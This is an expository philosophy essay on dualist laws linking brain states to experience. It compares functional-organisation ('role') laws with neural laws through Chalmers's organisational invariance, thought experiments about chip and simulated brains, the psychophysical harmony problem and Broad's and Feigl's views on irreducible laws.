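# Dualist laws of brain and experience, and whether functional organisation alone fixes what is felt

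## What a law linking brain and experience says

Dualism is the view that mind and body are fundamentally different in kind. Most Western philosophers held some version of it from antiquity until well into the modern era. Materialism is the view that the mind is entirely physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, revised 2025) reports that in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 22 per cent accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, compared with 51 per cent for materialism.

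Many dualists today hold that laws of nature tie the mind to the brain, much as the law of gravity ties mass to attraction. They disagree about what goes into those laws. Some think a pain accompanies a certain pattern of cause and effect, which brains have and a machine made of silicon chips might have too. Others think that the neurons themselves matter, that the physical layout of the causes matters, or that the pain belongs to a soul. Whether a working copy of a brain in some other material would feel anything depends on which view is right.

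### Experience, and two ways to be a dualist

An experience, as the word is used here, is what it is like for someone to feel, see or hear something. Gertler's *Dualism* gives the examples of the feel of a tickle in the toe, the taste of a lemon drop and the smell of coffee. Philosophers also speak of "qualia" or "phenomenal properties". The word covers the way a ripe tomato's red looks. It leaves out much of what minds do, such as telling ripe tomatoes from green ones, which a sorting machine can also do.

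Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties of physical things. On this view, a brain (or the whole animal) has a pain as well as a mass and a temperature, and the pain is something beyond everything in the physical description. Substance dualists hold that whoever feels the pain is a non-physical thing, a soul. "Substance" has traditionally meant either a thing that can exist by itself or a single thing that lasts through time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Descartes seems to have thought the mind was a substance in both senses. Martine Nida-Rümelin, a present-day dualist, defends a unitary immaterial subject without holding that it could exist on its own. The division between the two camps is not sharp. Chalmers, whose work helped to revive property dualism in the 1990s, has explained that he meant the label to be neutral about non-physical substances, and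 he has since said that he prefers substance dualism.

Why believe either? Two thought experiments carry much of the weight. Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, knows every physical fact about colour vision and still seems to learn something when she first sees red. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that feels nothing, and many people find no contradiction in the idea. Dualists conclude that the physical facts do not entail the facts about experience. (Some physicalists reply that the entailment holds although nobody can see why it does.)

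If physical facts don't entail facts about experience, something else has to explain why experience follows the brain so closely, for example why a blow to the thumb hurts and an anaesthetic stops the pain. Dualists usually answer with a psychophysical law, a law of nature that fixes which experience goes with which physical condition. Gertler compares this to a case where lighting candles and reciting certain words reliably conjures up ghosts. The connection could be lawful, but that wouldn't make the ghosts physical.

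### Strength and shape

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) separates two questions about psychophysical laws. The first is about their strength: whether they hold with logical or metaphysical necessity, so that no possible world could have the brain without the experience, or are contingent, as the law of gravity seems to be. The second is about their shape, meaning which physical properties they link to experience. These could be chemical properties, quantum-mechanical properties or the brain's abstract causal organisation.

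Physicalists and dualists usually disagree about whether the laws linking brain and experience are necessary. A typical dualist thinks they are contingent, holding in the actual world but not in a zombie world, and that this difference is what it means for experience to be something extra. White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, instead argues that at least some properties have their powers essentially. Nothing would count as negative charge if it were not disposed to attract positive charge, and some physical properties may likewise be essentially disposed to produce experiences, which are still non-physical. The laws then hold in every possible world. White favours this view because it eases an old difficulty about how a mental event and a brain event can both cause the same action. But it also makes zombies impossible, even if they are still conceivable, so a dualist who accepts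 it gives up the zombie argument, which persuades many people of dualism.

Whether a law linking brain and experience is contingent or necessary does not settle which features of the brain it mentions. Either kind of law could mention neurons, or a pattern of causes that neurons share with chips. Dualism therefore answers only the question of whether the laws are contingent or necessary, and a dualist can hold that experience depends on function or on material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) supports this point. It distinguishes the hard problem (what consciousness is, and why there is any) from what it calls the mapping problem (which organisation goes with which experience). It finds that the mapping problem remains a proper question under property dualism, where psychophysical laws supply the mapping, and under a substance dualism whose laws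 connect soul and body.

They exclude law-free dualism because it posits no laws linking brain and experience. They also exclude epiphenomenalism, the view that the brain produces experiences but experiences have no effects, arguing that such experiences would leave no evidence from which anyone could work out the mapping. But this objection concerns only whether the laws can be discovered. An epiphenomenalist still believes that laws run from brain to experience, and those laws have some particular form even if nobody could establish it.

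### The form of a law

Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, gives a schema that makes the question of shape easy to see. It amounts to this:

*It is a fundamental law that, for any x, if x has physical property P, then x has experience E.*

"Fundamental" means that the law does not follow from deeper laws; Schaffer's historical examples are Newton's F = ma and Schrödinger's equation. To state a particular law, one fills the two blanks. The stock example puts the firing of C-fibres in place of P and pain in place of E. Nobody should take the neuroscience seriously. C-fibres are nerve fibres outside the brain that signal possible injury to the spinal cord, and people with phantom limbs feel pain without any such signal. A realistic entry would describe activity across several connected regions of the brain, and "C-fibre firing" merely holds its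 place. (Schaffer sets the schema up in order to attack it, since he doubts that anything so complicated as a neural state belongs in a fundamental law. That objection has a section of its own later.)

For souls the schema needs another ingredient. The body has the physical property and the soul has the experience, so the law must pair them, and Schaffer calls the pairing relation "tethering":

*It is a fundamental law that, for any x and y, if x has physical property P and tethering joins x to y, then y has experience E.*

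A substance dualist must explain what makes a given soul the soul of a given body, but a property dualist need not, because the brain that has property P is also what has experience E. Both must still specify what P is, and believing in souls does not help with that.

The schema also runs in only one direction. Even if everything with P has E, something without P could have E too, since another law might produce E from a different condition. A law linking neurons to pain therefore does not rule out pain in silicon. Someone who thinks that silicon could never feel pain must also claim that the list of pain laws is complete and that silicon satisfies none of them.

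### Functional organisation, role and realiser

One candidate for P is functional organisation, the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers defines it by a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency rules. These rules fix how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on those states. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012) states the same idea more formally. The state of the whole system is a list with one entry per component, and each entry has a rule that gives its next value from the old list and the inputs.

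A toy case, without inputs or outputs, shows how little the definition asks about material. Take two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off. At every step A takes the state that B had a moment before, and B takes the opposite of the state that A had. Four combinations are possible, and the rules lead from each to the next:

| State now (A, B) | State at the next step (A, B) |
|---|---|
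| off, off | off, on |
| off, on | on, on |
| on, on | on, off |
| on, off | off, off |

The last row leads back to the first, so the pair goes round for ever in a cycle of four steps.

The device can be built from neurons, with "on" meaning firing. Cell B fires spontaneously unless inhibited. One fibre from B excites A, and another from A inhibits B. The device can also be built from switches, with "on" meaning closed. A spring keeps B closed unless current through A pulls it open, and A closes only when current has just passed through B. With suitable delays, both versions match the table, though they share no material and work by almost entirely different physical processes.

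Two lamps on a timer can blink in the same order and run through the same four states without having the organisation, because lamp A does nothing to lamp B. If A is held off in the neural pair or in the switches, B stays on, but if lamp A is held dark, lamp B keeps blinking on schedule. Chalmers requires the rules to hold for every state the system could be in, including those it never enters. This is his reply to the charge, which John Searle and Hilary Putnam pressed in different forms, that one can read almost any organisation into almost any object. Searle's example was his wall running a word processor. Two components with two states each make only four rules, which many things obey. A thousand components with ten states each make at least 10^1000 rules, and a wall would not obey them all.

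In the example, A's *role* is what it does in the pattern, which is to come on after B has been on and turn B off. Its *realiser* is whatever carries out that role in a particular device, here a nerve cell or a switch. The pair's four-step rhythm depends only on the roles, while properties such as its weight or its need for oxygen depend on the realisers. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives every change that leaves the causal pattern intact, including the replacement of small parts by others that do the same job. Most properties are not invariant. An aeroplane on the ground is not flying, even if its internal causal pattern is the same as it was in the air. A stomach whose parts are replaced with metal ones that interact in the same pattern will eventually stop breaking down food. The dispute over psychophysical laws is largely about whether experience is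 more like the rhythm, which is invariant, or more like digestion, which is not.

The pattern also depends on how finely we divide the system. A brain has two components if we divide it into hemispheres, but vastly more if we divide it into neurons. Chalmers chooses a level of detail fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain.

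### One pain law in three versions

Suppose that F is the functional organisation of a human brain at that grain, in the state it is in when its owner has a toothache, and that N is the type of neural activity that accompanies toothaches. Three laws then compete for the same pain:

- The role law: anything with organisation F feels pain.
- The neural law: anything with neural activity of type N feels pain.
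- The mixed law: anything with organisation F, and with living neurons as its realisers, feels pain.

The three laws have different implications for some hypothetical cases. If organisation F were built out of silicon, the role law would imply that the system has a toothache, but the other two would not. If a slab of tissue grown in a dish showed activity N but had no connection to anything like the rest of a brain, only the neural law would apply to it. The mixed law is logically the weakest, since it follows from each of the others, provided that neurons in organisation F always show activity N. A defender of the role law can therefore accept the mixed law as true and regard its clause about neurons as unnecessary. A defender of the mixed law also claims that it is complete, meaning that no other law yields pain.

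A mixed law could require carbon instead of neurons. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the objection that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being would lack consciousness, because consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of carbon. (Such a duplicate may be impossible, since in an atmosphere with oxygen it would breathe out silicon dioxide, which is a solid.) The carbon law would allow consciousness in some artificial tissue that the neural version excludes.

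Other objections are harder to classify. Critics of the Neuron Doctrine, the idea that action potentials explain everything worth explaining, think that more of the brain's complexity matters to consciousness. A neurotransmitter might matter because of its effects on the cells around it, in which case F was too coarse and should be replaced by a role law at a finer grain. But if it matters because of the kind of molecule it is, the role law is wrong at every grain. The same laboratory finding about chemistry and experience could fit either explanation.

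### Organisational invariance, and what it leaves open

The general claim behind the role law is Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, according to which any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences exactly like that system's. Functional isomorphs are systems that share a fine-grained functional organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. Their states must correspond because a sleeping twin may have the same wiring as someone awake but does not have the same experiences. The principle rules out both an isomorph that feels nothing and one that sees blue where the original sees red.

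This principle constrains the laws but is not itself a law. It does not specify which organisation goes with toothache and which with the smell of coffee, and Chalmers expects it to follow from some deeper law (the next section discusses his suggestion). His argument for the principle, a thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one at a time, also comes later.

The invariance principle is a claim about what is nomologically possible, that is, what the actual laws of nature permit. A world without relativity is conceivable, but, as Chalmers remarks, this does not refute Einstein. Likewise, the conceivability of an unfeeling silicon isomorph does not refute invariance. A dualist can hold both that zombies might have existed and that the actual laws rule them out, because the zombie argument is about the strength of the laws linking brain and experience, while invariance is about their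 shape.

Invariance is also conditional. It applies to any silicon isomorphs there may be, but does not say that anyone could build one. Searle once suggested that replacing neurons with silicon might slowly paralyse the patient. Chalmers answers that the silicon would then have failed to copy the organisation, so the principle would not apply. The same would be true if some part of what neurons do cannot be computed. Whether a chip does a neuron's job well or badly therefore neither proves nor refutes invariance. It only helps show whether there can be silicon systems to which the principle applies.

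### Three systems for testing the laws

Three imaginary systems will serve to test every candidate law. One is the *partly replaced brain*, a living brain in which chips do the work of some of the neurons. Chalmers gives each chip transducers that turn incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into digital signals, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical output. Where two neighbouring cells have both been replaced, an ordinary digital link can connect their chips, so that chemical signalling remains only at the edge of the silicon region. This system is awkward for the mixed law, because its defenders have to decide whether neurons must carry all of the organisation, most of it, or only the part that deals with teeth.

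The *chip brain* consists wholly of chips, one in place of each neuron and with the same connections, and transducers link it to a body. If other cells, such as glia, turn out to contribute to the functional organisation, chips replace them too. The chip brain shares none of the original's biochemistry, but it is built to be a functional isomorph of the original, so under the role law it feels what the original felt.

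The *simulated brain* is the same organisation run as a program on a conventional computer. No part of the machine permanently corresponds to a neuron, as a chip does. The neurons' states are numbers in memory that a processor reads and rewrites, so one "neuron" affects another only through the processor. Whether this counts as the same functional organisation is disputed. Chalmers thinks that a suitable simulation does have it, because the circuits and voltages inside the computer actually affect one another in the required pattern. On this view, a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane only because a hurricane has to involve wind and air, whereas an organisational invariant is present wherever the pattern is.

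Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set a stricter condition. They call a system an external simulation if an observer only interprets its states as standing for another system's. A system implements a computation if its physical states follow the right transitions over the whole range of inputs and disturbances. It intrinsically realises the computation only if those states are also real causal divisions in the machine and do not depend on how an observer groups them. (Duplication, which also reproduces the physical make-up, is stronger still, and the chip brain does not achieve it.) Like Chalmers's principle, their main result is conditional: *if* consciousness is an invariant of this intrinsic organisation, then a simulation that realises the organisation is conscious. They also report a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues based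 on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a stored-program computer can match another system's function completely without matching its experience. On a theory of that kind, a chip brain might feel a toothache that its simulated counterpart did not, even though both would complain of it in the same words.

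## A law that mentions only functional organisation

The role law is more common among materialists, many of whom hold that being in pain is just being in a state that plays pain's functional role. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) accepts the law but remains a dualist. On his view, which he calls non-reductive functionalism, a law of nature guarantees that the right organisation comes with pain, but the pain is something further. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers borrows an analogy from the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. If you take away a colour's hue, arguably nothing worth calling a colour remains, yet a colour also has saturation and brightness, so it isn't just its hue. Experience might likewise need function without being identical to it.

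### Awareness and the structure of experience

Chalmers proposes a law that experience and awareness always occur together. He uses "awareness" in a purely functional sense. A system is aware of some information when that information is directly available to guide a wide range of its behaviour, including speech if it can speak. He starts from the correlation between awareness and experience that people can check in their own case.

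The definition includes the word "directly" to exclude facts that a person knows but is not thinking about. Someone who knows that there is a bicycle downstairs, but is not thinking about it, has to recall the fact before using it, and has no bicycle experience in the meantime. The definition says "available" because people experience plenty that they never act on. When you suddenly notice that a drill has been running outside for some time, it can seem that you were hearing it all along. The philosopher Ned Block offers this as a case of experience without access. Chalmers replies that the information was available, but you had not used it.

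People with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and say that they see nothing in part of the visual field. If an experimenter makes them guess whether a light there is red or green, they are right far more often than wrong. The information reaches their forced guesses but not their spontaneous reports or plans. That is not a "wide range" of uses, so in Chalmers's sense they are not aware of the light.

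Blindsight is a weak test of the law, though the law seems to get it right. We conclude that these patients lack visual experience from what they say and what they cannot do, and this evidence is itself functional. Chalmers points this out to show that such cases cannot refute the law, but for the same reason they can do little to confirm it. Most of the support comes from the first person, where what one experiences matches what one can report in too much detail to be chance.

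An experience also has the same structure as the corresponding information available for report and control. Chalmers calls this the principle of structural coherence, and colour is his clearest example. People can arrange the colours they see by resemblance, and the arrangement needs three dimensions. One convenient set of axes runs from red to green, from yellow to blue and from black to white. Orange then lies closer to red than to green.

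The processing has the same structure. The retina has three kinds of cone cell, each sensitive to its own overlapping band of wavelengths, and the visual cortex turns their signals into something like values on three axes. Later parts of the brain therefore receive the colour of an orange scarf as a position in a three-dimensional space, where orange again lies closer to red than to green. Chalmers thinks we could have predicted this without looking inside the head, because people couldn't sort paint samples or say which shades are alike if the brain had lost the information. Similar reasoning applies to the layout of shapes in the visual field, its sharp centre and vague edges, and the intensity of a pain, which seems to correspond to how far the pain takes over later processing.

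But an experience has a quality as well as a structure. Imagine someone whose colour experiences are the same as yours but with red and green exchanged. If the colour space is symmetrical along that axis, the distances between colours stay the same. Orange (which this person experiences as a yellowish green) is still closer to the tomato's colour than to the lettuce's. Structural coherence holds for both of you, so it cannot determine which of you sees red. Organisational invariance is a stronger claim, since it implies that the experiences of two functional isomorphs have the same quality as well as the same structure.

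A correlation in human beings does not by itself establish a law for all systems. Every known case of awareness with experience has other features too, and the true law might require awareness plus one of these, which Chalmers calls an X-factor. Perhaps awareness yields experience only in Australians, or only within a hundred million miles of a star. Nobody takes these suggestions seriously, because the extra clause explains nothing. It is like adding an exception to Newton's third law for objects made of gold. Chalmers puts biology in the same class. He suspects that people want a biological ingredient because they feel, rightly, that function alone does not amount to experience, and so they look for something physical to add. But adding biology does not amount to experience either, and a dualist already has a law that connects function to experience.

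This is a good diagnosis of one motive for believing in a biological ingredient, but I don't think it makes biology as arbitrary as nationality. Neurons carry out the awareness in every case anyone has examined at first hand, so the same data would fit a law that mentioned neural activity and treated organisation as irrelevant. Chalmers can answer that awareness at least helps explain what people judge and say about their experiences, but he concedes that the argument is tentative and depends on simplicity. He relies more on the thought experiments in which chips replace neurons, discussed in their own sections below.

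### A simpler law underneath

Chalmers expects organisational invariance to follow from more basic laws, just as higher-level regularities in physics follow from basic laws and the physical circumstances. He thinks it would be odd for the universe to have basic laws about things as vague as "awareness" or as complex as the organisation of a human brain, which has billions of components. Others object to neural laws on the same grounds of complexity. Invariance also doesn't specify which experiences go with which organisations, or how simple an organisation can be before experience vanishes. Basic laws, taken with all the physical facts, should settle such questions.

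His tentative candidate is a law about information. He defines an information space as a set of possible states with relations of difference among them. Two physical conditions count as the same information state if they have the same effect along a given causal pathway. A light switch, for example, can rest in infinitely many positions, but it has only two states with respect to the lamp, which is on for all the positions near the top and off for the rest. Experiences also form information spaces, but they are sorted by resemblance instead of causal effects. The space of colour experiences is the three-dimensional one above, and the coding in the visual cortex realises the same space.

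Chalmers suggests that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect, and that this is the basic link between brain and experience. Stated as a law, the suggestion would be roughly as follows.

*For any x, if x physically realises an information state of a suitable kind, then x has an experience that realises the same information state.*

Such a law would fit well with invariance. Which information a system realises depends only on which differences in it affect what happens next. A functional isomorph has the same pattern of differences, so it realises the same information whatever it is made of. The law would also fit with structural coherence, since both sides of the law share one structure.

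Chalmers also looks to information because of how people talk about experience. When you see red, the parts of your brain that produce speech receive only a position in colour space, not the wavelengths of the light or the firing rates of the cells. A system in that situation, even a zombie, could say only that red and green are different, and would naturally treat the difference as a brute quality that words cannot capture. So information explains why people judge their experiences to be mysterious, and Chalmers thinks it would be a strange coincidence if the experiences had an unrelated source.

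The phrase "of a suitable kind" causes trouble because information in this sense exists wherever there is causation. A thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If all information has an experiential aspect, there is something it is like to be a thermostat, though its experience is presumably very simple. Chalmers is willing to take this seriously. He finds no obvious place for experience to stop as we move down from people through mice and fish to slugs, and any exact threshold looks arbitrary. He also notes that the other fundamental properties we know of, such as mass, are found throughout the universe, not only in a few complicated systems.

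A dualist who finds that too much can restrict the law to certain information. Some restriction seems necessary even within one brain, because much of the brain's information, including whatever guides a blindsight patient's guesses, is not part of the person's experience. (If that information has experiences of its own, they belong to some other subject.) The obvious restriction is to information that is directly available for global control. But that is awareness again, the high-level notion that was supposed to be unfit for a basic law. Chalmers acknowledges that the law needs more detail here but does not supply it.

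The law is also consistent with invariance without entailing it. An information state is only a position in a structure, and a person whose red and green experiences are exchanged has experiences with the same structure as yours. To rule out such a person, the law would also have to fix the quality at each position. Chalmers presents the proposal as a template for a theory, and says that the ideas in this part of the book are "the most likely to be entirely wrong".

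### The nation of China and the water pipes

If experience depends only on functional organisation, then systems very unlike brains could feel pain. Block imagined the people of China each doing the work of one neuron, receiving and sending signals by radio instead of through synapses. The population would have to be ten or a hundred times larger, but this hardly affects the argument. The whole nation would then have the functional organisation of a brain, and Block thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Searle made the same objection using water pipes and wind machines.

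The role law applies to both systems. It implies that the nation's toothache would feel exactly like yours, however slowly it went. Chalmers suggests imagining the nation sped up about a million times, so that it looks like a brain. Without that speed-up, a toothache that lasts you one second would last the nation about eleven and a half days.

People who object mainly to a mind made of other minds might add a clause to the law that excludes systems with people as their working parts. Chalmers finds such a clause as arbitrary as the one about Australians. It also would not exclude the water pipes, which contain no minds.

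Chalmers's main reply is that it seems just as counterintuitive that 10^11 suitably organised neurons should give rise to experience, and yet they do. Nobody who looked at a lump of grey tissue without knowing what it was would expect it to see colours. If the speeded-up nation were also shrunk to the size of a head, it would look much like a brain with tiny people in place of neurons, and it is hard to say why neurons should be better at producing experience.

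Block answers that we know neurons can produce experience, but we don't know this about people with radios. Chalmers agrees that this leaves the matter open. His reply weakens the objection by showing that a feeling of absurdity is a poor guide to what the laws of nature permit, but it doesn't support the role law. Someone who believes the neural law can accept the reply and add that neurons are the surprising exception. It therefore remains undecided whether the nation feels anything and, if it does, whether its toothache is like ours. Both positions are consistent, and asking the nation can't settle the matter, because by hypothesis it complains of toothache either way.

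### One brain, many organisations

A law about functional organisation has to specify a level of detail, since a brain has a different organisation at each level. Chalmers's invariance principle allows for this by saying that every conscious system has *some* organisation such that any other system with that organisation has the same experiences. The level must be detailed enough to fix both the system's behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it.

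The clause about mechanisms matters more than it seems to. Components A and B from the earlier example went round a cycle of four combined states, so one can redescribe them as a single component with four states, each leading to the next. This description fixes everything the pair will do, but a dial with four positions also satisfies it, and so do the four seasons, although neither contains anything that corresponds to A acting on B. In the same way, one could describe a brain as a single component with an astronomical number of states, and a table of which state follows which would fix all of its behaviour. If this were the organisation that mattered, a machine that merely looked up its next state in the table would feel whatever the person with that brain feels, such as a toothache.

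Chalmers prefers descriptions with many interacting components because a single-component description leaves out structure. That seems the right choice for a role law, but behaviour cannot justify it, since the look-up machine behaves just as you do. A defender of the law must hold that experience depends on the inner pattern of causes itself, apart from the behaviour it produces.

Many-component descriptions also help answer Putnam and Searle's charge that nearly anything implements nearly any program, from which Searle concluded that what a thing computes is relative to an observer. Chalmers supports his counterfactual requirement, that the rules hold even for states a system never enters, by estimating the odds of meeting it by luck. In the small example, A and B have four combined states. If each were equally likely to lead to any of the four, a device would have a 1 in 4^4, or 1 in 256,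 chance of matching all four rules. With N combined states, the chance is 1 in N^N. For a brain-like system, Chalmers supposes a billion components with ten states each, which makes N a 1 followed by a billion zeros. These odds are low enough to dismiss some critics' suggestion that the economy of Bolivia or the contents of a pail might happen to have the organisation of a mind.

These odds assume that someone has already divided the system into parts and states. An observer who may regroup the states at will has an enormous number of further chances to find a match. Chalmers says that the freedom to choose a division does not change the result, but this relies heavily on another condition he adds, that each component must occupy its own separate region of the system. The condition rules out groupings in which "component 17" is a different scattered collection of molecules at every moment.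 He allows that the details of the definition could be tightened or loosened. That flexibility is harmless in explaining how a computer works, but it is more of a problem for a law of nature, because whether a system is in pain should not depend on which definition of implementation a philosopher finds convenient.

Even with a fixed definition, every complex system implements many organisations at once. Chalmers accepts this, and holds that observers choose which organisation to study but whether a system implements it is a matter of fact. For the role law, though, it raises a question about counting. Your brain without one particular neuron also has a very rich organisation, so does it have a second toothache, almost the same as yours? Invariance does not answer this, since it applies only once someone has picked out a conscious system. A complete set of laws would have to specify which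 systems are conscious.

### Why pain goes with avoidance

Besides specifying a physical condition, the law must pair it with a particular experience. Damage to the body puts the brain into a state that makes the animal pull away, and that state comes with pain. The laws could conceivably have paired that state with pleasure, and paired the state that makes the animal seek more with pain. People would then avoid pleasant experiences and willingly inflict agony on those they love. Cutter and Crummett argue in *Psychophysical Harmony* that we need to explain why our world is not like this. They use the term "psychophysical harmony" for the general fact that experiences fit so well with what we do and say.

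Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, gives a similar example in which oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people still eat them eagerly and praise the flavour. He also imagines laws that pair every brain state with the same lukewarm sensation all over the body. Under these laws, people would have almost no inner life, but they would still sort colours and write restaurant reviews.

Natural selection explains why we have a state that damage causes and that causes withdrawal. Given that pain goes with withdrawal, it also explains why we feel pain when injured. But it does not explain the fit between pain and withdrawal, because it cannot change the laws of nature. And if physical causes suffice for everything the body does, an animal with the inverted experiences would have behaved the same way and left as many offspring.

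Pautz identifies three assumptions behind the puzzle: experiences are distinct from physical and functional states; some of them are good or bad, or give reasons for belief, by their very nature; and the physical world is causally closed. A dualist accepts the first. One could reject the second and hold that pain is bad only because we dislike and avoid it. Then whatever experience went with avoidance would be a bad one, and there would be no coincidence. Cutter and Crummett reply with a disembodied mind whose experience is exactly that of a torture victim. It has no body with which to avoid anything, and its experience still seems bad. (They also argue that denying the third assumption does not help by itself, because pleasure could have been what caused withdrawal.)

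A law that mentions only functional organisation does not explain the fit between an experience and its role. If we swapped the experiences in the role laws for pain and pleasure, the new laws would still mention only functional organisation, and functional isomorphs would still have the same experiences as one another. Organisational invariance would therefore be just as true in this inverted world as in ours. It guarantees that all systems with a given role have the same experience, but not that the experience suits the role.

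Structural coherence explains part of the puzzle better. People judge that orange resembles red more than green, and under most conceivable laws this judgement would be false of their experiences. If one simple law makes the structure of experience match the structure of the information behind it, many separate coincidences reduce to one. Chalmers counts it as a point in favour of the double-aspect law that such judgements come out true. But swapping pleasure and pain can preserve structure, just as swapping red and green can. Intense pains would become intense pleasures and faint pains faint pleasures, with all the resemblances intact. Such a swap would not be harmless at all, whereas swapping colours seems fairly harmless because people with inverted colours would use "reddish" for the experience they have and would speak truly.

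Cutter and Crummett extend the point to materialists who identify pain with a functional state. If pain is the state that causes avoidance, the harmony between pain and avoidance follows. But functionalism in general claims only that pain is some functional state, and before looking at the evidence we had no reason to expect it to be the one that causes avoidance. The same reasoning applies to the dualist. The general claim that there is a role law for pain leaves the harmony unexplained, while a claim that specifies the law already includes that harmony.

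A different kind of role law would explain the fit. In a note, Cutter and Crummett describe a law on which a physical state produces whichever experience gives reasons that best match the state's function. The physical side of this law could mention organisation alone, but the law as a whole would also mention reasons. It would also be goal-directed, with a good match between function and reasons as its goal, which makes it very unlike the laws of physics. Cutter and Crummett favour God as the explanation. To illustrate their reasoning with artificial numbers, they suppose that harmony is fifty times likelier given theism than given atheism. Someone who thought atheism ten times as probable as theism should then think theism five times as probable as atheism. The factor of fifty is the weak point, because it depends on treating the harmonious laws as a few among very many conceivable ones,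 with no special claim to be true, and nobody knows how probable a fundamental law is before looking at the world. Someone who doubts the number can still accept that the original role law leaves the fit unexplained.

Other responses do not involve God. In *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, Gómez-Torrente (2023) defends dualism against the charge of improbable luck by anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that only some possible worlds contain anyone who could raise the question. This may explain some of the harmony, but it is less clear that it explains all of it. Cutter and Crummett observe, about a similar appeal to many universes, that creatures with pleasure and pain exchanged could still be observers and wonder about their luck. In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch proposes that pain makes its subjects try to avoid it because of how it feels. On that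 view, the feeling has causal powers of its own, so a law that runs only from organisation to experience would be incomplete at best.

Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, raises the prior question of why the psychophysical laws apply to anything in the universe at all. A role law for pain might have mentioned an organisation that no physical system ever has, in which case the law would have held but nothing would have felt pain.

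### The three test systems, and systems unlike a brain

Under the role law, the owner of a partly replaced brain feels what he or she felt before, as long as each chip's output depends on its input as the neuron's did. It does not matter how many neurons have been replaced, whether they were the ones that deal with teeth, or how a chip does its work. Chalmers allows a chip to use a look-up table, because a single neuron is one component and the law, at that grain, does not depend on what happens inside a component. The chip brain has the same organisation throughout, so it has the same toothache.

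The simulated brain is a harder case, because its "neurons" affect one another only through a processor. But Chalmers requires only that the components occupy separate places, as locations in memory do, and that each state reliably cause the next, by whatever route. By this standard the simulated brain has the toothache too, provided that each neuron needs only a finite number of states and that a computer can calculate the transitions. Some simulations might not meet Kanai and Ma's stricter standard.

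In all three verdicts, we start from a brain that has experiences and infer that a copy has them too. Organisational invariance gives no verdict on a system that is not a copy. A language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text, is not a functional isomorph of any brain, so the principle does not settle whether it feels anything. A model that talked about toothache exactly as a person does would produce the same outputs as the person, but the role law also requires the same inner organisation.

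It is unclear whether the link between awareness and experience applies to language models. One can ask whether information in a model is directly available for global control, but Chalmers warns that "awareness" has a clear meaning only for systems of roughly human complexity, and he already finds its application uncertain somewhere below the level of flies. The double-aspect law, if unrestricted, would give some experience to a language model, but also to a thermostat. Invariance implies only that the whole of the brain's organisation is enough for a toothache, so to say more, a defender of the role law would have to know which features of that organisation the toothache depends on.

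## A law linking a neural state to pain

The role law does not refer to neurons. Its simplest rival is the law that whatever has C-fibre firing is in pain. This seems like something a science of pain might one day establish, but a dualist needs it, or some replacement for it, to be a basic law of nature, because on the dualist's view nothing more fundamental gives rise to the pain. Several philosophers doubt that nature contains basic laws of this kind, and their doubts also apply to the role law.

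C-fibre firing is only a stand-in for the real correlate of pain, which Schaffer describes as a pattern of activity across a "pain matrix" of connected brain regions, including the somatosensory cortices, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Pautz (2020), in *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, gives a more realistic law, in which the overall firing rate in the pain matrix determines the intensity of the pain by a linear formula. One such law would cover many pains, much as one law of gravitation covers every pair of masses. It faces the same objections as the C-fibre law, so the simpler example is sufficient here.

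### From the smell of ammonia to billions of neurons

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms. If chemistry is entirely mechanical, the archangel could work out, without ever encountering ammonia, that three hydrogen atoms combine with one nitrogen atom to form it and that it dissolves readily in water. The archangel could also predict what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the olfactory nerve, but could not know that it has any smell, let alone that particular smell, without smelling it or being told.

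Broad concluded that there must be "trans-physical" laws connecting arrangements of particles with sensible qualities, with at least one irreducible law for each kind of quality, such as colour, smell or temperature. He thought that even within one kind, nobody could predict a new case from the old ones. For example, someone who had never seen sky-blue could not work out from other colours and their vibrations that a certain vibration would go with that shade.

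Broad saw nothing "mysterious or unscientific" in such laws. Once we have found one, we can use it to make predictions like any other. He compared them to laws in chemistry. As far as anyone then knew, the law giving the properties of silver chloride was "unique and ultimate". It was not an instance of a general law about compounds, nor did it follow from one law about silver compounds and another about chlorine compounds. The only way to learn it was to study samples of silver chloride. Within a few years, quantum mechanics began to explain chemical bonding, which weakened the comparison. Broad had allowed for this, saying that an apparently irreducible law within the physical world might always reflect our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weakness at mathematics. He thought the smell of ammonia was different, because even his archangel, who has neither limitation, could not predict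 it. But without the chemical examples, the laws about experience had few apparent parallels, and later critics objected to that.

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl called these laws "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means having to do with laws). *A new argument for mind-brain identity* (Aranyosi 2010) quotes the passage, in which Feigl gives two reasons for thinking them unlike any other law in science. First, they connect events that anyone can check with events that only one person has access to, so the presence or absence of the experience makes no difference to the public evidence. Second, no future physics or biology, however rich, would allow anyone to derive them. Broad had already made this second point, but Feigl used it as an objection to the laws. He thought they were odd but not incoherent.

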